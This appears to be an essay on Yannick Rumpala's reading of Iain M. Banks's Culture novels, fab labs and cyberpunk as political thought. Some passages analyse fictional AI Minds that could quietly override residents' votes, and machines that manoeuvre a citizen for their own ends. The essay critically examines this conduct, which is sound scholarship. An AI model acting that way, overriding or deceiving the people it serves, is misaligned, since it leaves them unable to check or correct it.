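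Langlet's (2020) discussion of a John Brunner novel in which people have to pay for air suggests what closer reading can add. She observes that readers feel surprise and something like scandal, because they regard air as the clearest case of a common good. Rumpala often gives a work only a line or two, which is enough to state its political hypothesis but not to convey the shock that makes a reader care about it. Ray similarly complains that contributors to the Quebec collection discuss plots and characters without considering them as aesthetic creations.

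In the 2016 article, Rumpala says he is interested in the symbolic content of these works, and he gives form little attention beyond noting that images often reach more people than books. He addressed form more directly in the discussion at Cité des sciences, where he explained that dystopias dominate because a good story is easier to write when things go badly. He considered solarpunk, a recent and more hopeful subgenre with gentle technologies and considerate communities, still more of a manifesto than a body of novels. If he is right, the number of disaster stories is an unreliable measure of a society's anxiety, since some exist only because disaster makes a better plot.

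## Artificial intelligence, digital fabrication and cyberpunk

Rumpala had been interested in automated abundance, one of the six lines of flight in his 2018 book, for years before the book appeared. By January 2010 he had posted a text called "Anarchy in a world of machines" on his blog. A reader's comment under The New Atlantis' *Ambiguous Utopia* links to the text and describes the society in Iain M. Banks's novels as a "computer-aided" anarchy. *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, an article he later published in the journal *Technology in Society* (Rumpala, 2012), uses the novels to examine how intelligent machines could affect a community's political life.

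### The Culture and its Minds

The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, spread thinly across the galaxy. Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, counts ten works about it that Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* explains how it works. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star. At the centre of each ring is a Hub, where an artificial intelligence runs the transport, factories and communications. This intelligence is often a Mind, one of the most powerful machines in the Culture. Minds also run the starships, the largest of which carry millions of people. The ships do not need people aboard, and Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so nobody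 has to take a job, and people who do work treat it as a hobby.

### Politics without a state

In the first of the article's three parts, Rumpala argues that the novels can help people address political questions that go beyond the stories. Highly evolved machines could become widely used in organising any society. In the Culture, they manage most community affairs, which frees the population for spiritual or fun activities.

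One such question is how much politics would remain. When a town has too few houses, its council has to decide who gets one. An Orbital has room and materials for almost everybody, so this dispute doesn't arise. But Banks mentions that Plates, the sections of an Orbital, often have their own guidelines on how much air travel is appropriate. Abundance cannot settle this question, because people flying for pleasure disturb residents who want quiet.

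In the second part, Rumpala finds correspondences between the Culture's supposed founding principles and anarchist thought. In Banks's essay, the Culture has no laws, only manners, and people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, and the humans and machines it would affect may vote.

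Banks derives this arrangement from life in space. A state can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship that produces nearly everything it needs can leave. Destroying the ship would also destroy whatever it might have contributed. The people on board depend on each other to stay alive. Banks sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without".

Rumpala also concludes that the novels raise challenges leaving the various currents of anarchism "in a way outdistanced". He does not specify the challenges in his abstract, but one possibility comes from *God and the State*, in which the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin accepted the bootmaker's authority on boots, provided that he remained free to criticise and check it. Anyone can check a bootmaker by walking in the boots or asking another bootmaker. A resident who doubts a Mind's plan for an Orbital's factories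 can ask a second Mind, but she cannot judge either answer herself.

The third part connects the novels to real technology. Rumpala points to the computerisation and automation of technical systems, which seemed to be spreading into more social processes and their regulation. This describes automation in 2012, when automated share trading was already common but few people had software that could do everyday tasks for them. In 2025 OpenAI and other companies released AI agents that can browse the web and carry out tasks for their users. These agents act for individual customers under a company's control, whereas a Hub serves everyone on its Orbital.

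### Free, or dependent on the machines' goodwill?

If a woman on an Orbital wants a house by a lake, the Hub has it built and asks for nothing in return. She has no employer or landlord, and no police officer will come to her door. If freedom means that nobody interferes with her, she is about as free as a person can be.

Suppose she and her neighbours vote to keep the rest of the shore empty, and the Hub considers this a mistake. According to Banks, a Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out such decisions and monitors the results. Humans take turns at the job, but mostly as liaison officers. If the Hub quietly did something else, the residents would depend on a machine to find out. They would have even less say on a starship, where, Banks jokes, the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour.

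Philosophers in the republican tradition would say that the woman is not fully free. For them, a person lacks freedom whenever someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do, and their usual example is a slave with a kind master. She is far better off than a slave because she can leave, so a Mind that treated its residents badly could lose them. When the Culture went to war with the Idiran empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never came back. But someone who renounces the Culture altogether also loses its technology, and a Mind controls nearly every starship that could take her away.

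Banks answers the question mainly through the character of the machines. Other AIs design them to want to live, to understand things and to enjoy their own thinking. He thinks it quite possible that such machines would help further the aims of the civilisation that created them, and expects them to find filling the universe with copies of themselves boring. The few that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Power in the Culture is also widely spread, and Banks writes that its levers are "very short".

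All this makes kindness likely, at least in the story, but it gives the residents little power to enforce it. Banks prefers a planned economy to the market, but says that Earth's planned economies always lacked "continual, intimate and decisive participation" by the mass of citizens. The Culture hardly meets that standard itself. Its humans can vote on anything, yet they are unnecessary for much of the work that follows. Banks replies that the Culture has gone beyond economic planning, to an economy so much a part of society that it barely needs a separate name.

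Rumpala treats administration by machines as a political problem and thinks that anarchist theory has fallen behind it. His abstract gives no verdict, but this suggests that he does not think the absence of coercion settles the question. Judging by Banks's essay, the woman by the lake is free because nobody forces her to do anything, but dependent because this remains true only as long as the Minds want it to.

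In *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, Banks gives this objection to Horza, who fights for the Idirans and tells a Culture agent that her people are ruled by their machines. Anarchist readers have raised other concerns. Human Iterations' *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* (2008) treats the Culture as equal parts anarchist utopia and allegory of American hegemony. It describes comfortable citizens with overactive consciences who meddle abroad in the name of liberty. Literary scholars disagree about how to classify the Culture. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* rejects the choice between "utopia" and "empire" as a false dilemma, while *Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* presents the Culture as a self-questioning utopia.

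### A licence for authoritarian politics?

The harshest recent criticism concerns the Culture's admirers. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) ask why Banks, a socialist, appeals to the heads of technology companies. In 2018 Elon Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the Culture series the best picture of a future after artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's).

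Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture gives such readers an excuse. Someone who expects benevolent machines to bring abundance can regard mass job losses, and even the bypassing of democracy, as necessary to get there. They find a model for this in Special Circumstances, which does wrong for good ends. It is the secret service of Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. In *The Player of Games*, the machines manoeuvre a Culture citizen into a tournament that decides who holds power in a cruel empire, and the emperor dies and his empire collapses. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever decides that the normal rules no longer apply.

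Boucher and McAvan show that powerful people admire Banks, but not that his novels changed what any company did. They allow for this when they say that science fiction's influence was significant but not strictly decisive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the outlook of many of generative AI's creators and funders to the Singularity, the idea that machines will soon improve themselves beyond human understanding. It also lists Banks among the writers who have written well about AI's possible effects on society.

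Boucher and McAvan are also inconsistent about what is to blame. For most of the article they blame a simplistic reading that misses Banks's irony, but in their conclusion they blame the novels' own vision of machine intelligence as equal or superior to human life. Their account of Contact is much darker than Banks's. They write that Special Circumstances tries to push hostile civilisations into technological regression, while Banks says Contact prefers to help others develop their own potential. Banks is hardly neutral about his own utopia, and the fall of the empire in *The Player of Games* fits their description at least as well as his.

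Boucher and McAvan do not cite Rumpala, whose article came out six years before Musk's remark. His article addresses one part of their criticism. They fear that the novels depoliticise power by making government by superintelligent machines seem normal, but he uses the same novels to make that kind of government a political question again. However, his abstract deals with life inside a community and leaves out Special Circumstances and the Culture's treatment of outsiders. It also leaves out ownership. Minds are citizens of the Culture and nobody owns them, whereas companies own the AI systems that worry Boucher and McAvan. An executive could therefore agree with Rumpala's whole abstract and still use the Culture to promote a product.

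### Who controls a shared workshop?

Ownership matters more in Rumpala's work on digital fabrication. *« Fab labs », « makerspaces »* (Rumpala, 2014) deals with workshops where people share computer-controlled tools such as laser cutters and 3D printers, which build an object in layers from a digital file. The article appeared in a French journal on the social economy, which consists of cooperatives, associations and similar bodies. In the rest of the title, Rumpala asks whether the workshops stand "between innovation and emancipation", presenting them as places that might free people as well as produce new objects. Other researchers cite the article when they trace fab labs back to computer clubs and popular education movements, which promoted emancipation through making things.

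If the knob on a washing machine breaks and the manufacturer sells only the whole control panel, the machine's owner can print a new knob cheaply at a makerspace. For an afternoon, she controls a small means of production, which few factory workers ever do. But an association may own the printer and set the fees, the city may pay the rent, and the manufacturer may own the knob's design. Barcelona has created a public network of such workshops, so access there depends partly on what the city council funds. Members of a workshop have real control only if they also have a say in these decisions.

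Residents of the Culture can have almost any object they want without learning how to make it, whereas the woman with the broken washing machine has learned to make something but still has to pay for the plastic.

### Cyberpunk and machines with owners

Rumpala then turned to fiction in which companies control the machines. The French publisher Le Bélial' released his book *Cyberpunk's not dead* in 2021, and he made a similar case in two articles. Cyberpunk began in the mid-1980s with a group of mostly male North American writers, including William Gibson and Bruce Sterling. In *Entre désenchantement et problématisation* (2021), Rumpala argues that its strength was placing new technology within an emerging "technocapitalism", an economy in which technology and corporate power grow together, and showing the social damage that could follow. He thinks cyberpunk is largely dystopian, if a dystopia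 is a society where living conditions get worse for the great majority.

Rumpala (2023) develops the point about technology in *Dall’esuberanza tecnica al disincanto*, an article for an Italian journal of legal and social theory. He argues that technology in these novels always expands, until it fills people's homes and bodies and nobody thinks of living without it. It does not make life better for everyone, and most people become more dependent and less secure. In Lauren Beukes's *Moxyland*, a later South African novel in the same vein, people need a mobile phone to get food, housing and access to parts of the city. The police can also use the phone to give its owner an electric shock. Anyone who breaks the rules can be cut off, which leaves them with almost no way to live.

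In Orwell's *1984* the state watches people, but Rumpala observes that in cyberpunk anyone with the right equipment can. In Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, an entertainment company uses a small armed helicopter to guard one of its stars at a beach house, where she had asked for a week alone. Rumpala compares this to what the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman later called liquid surveillance, in which data flows from many devices, some of which look like harmless consumer goods. He also borrows the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law". A programmer who designs a door that opens only for paying customers has made a rule without a vote in parliament.

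The artificial intelligences in these novels are very different from Banks's Minds. Rumpala quotes a passage from Walter Jon Williams's *Hardwired* in which vast AIs manage the whole system for the benefit of governments and the powers that rule from orbit. He also describes the AIs in Gibson's *Neuromancer* as manipulative. An executive would find *Hardwired* much harder to use in advertising a product than the Culture. Because *Hardwired* makes clear whom the machines work for, it fills part of the gap that Boucher and McAvan's criticism exposes in the 2012 abstract.

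Rumpala finds some hope in cyberpunk. He sees lines of flight in the ways its characters use technology for purposes it wasn't designed for, much as members of a makerspace might repurpose a discarded printer.

One can object that a reader in the 2020s easily notices the predictions that came true. Rumpala mentions drones and internet-connected glasses, but he also points out the misses, such as video cassettes and the lack of mobile phones in Gibson's early novels. Gibson himself knew little about computers when he began, and reportedly wrote his first stories on an old typewriter. In a 1988 interview that Rumpala quotes, he said that the computers in his books were basically a metaphor for human memory. This weakens any claim that the novels forecast the digital economy, but it weakens Rumpala's argument less, because he treats fiction as a laboratory for thinking about social change.

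*Representing the Social Effects of Technocapitalism Through Fiction* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Sociology*, also argues that cyberpunk is more than speculation, but its index entry names no author, so there is no good reason to credit it to Rumpala. No statement by him about AI or robots from 2025 or 2026 has been found in French or English. His latest known remarks on AI are in the Italian article, which appeared in the journal's second issue for 2022 but is dated 2023 in its recommended citation.
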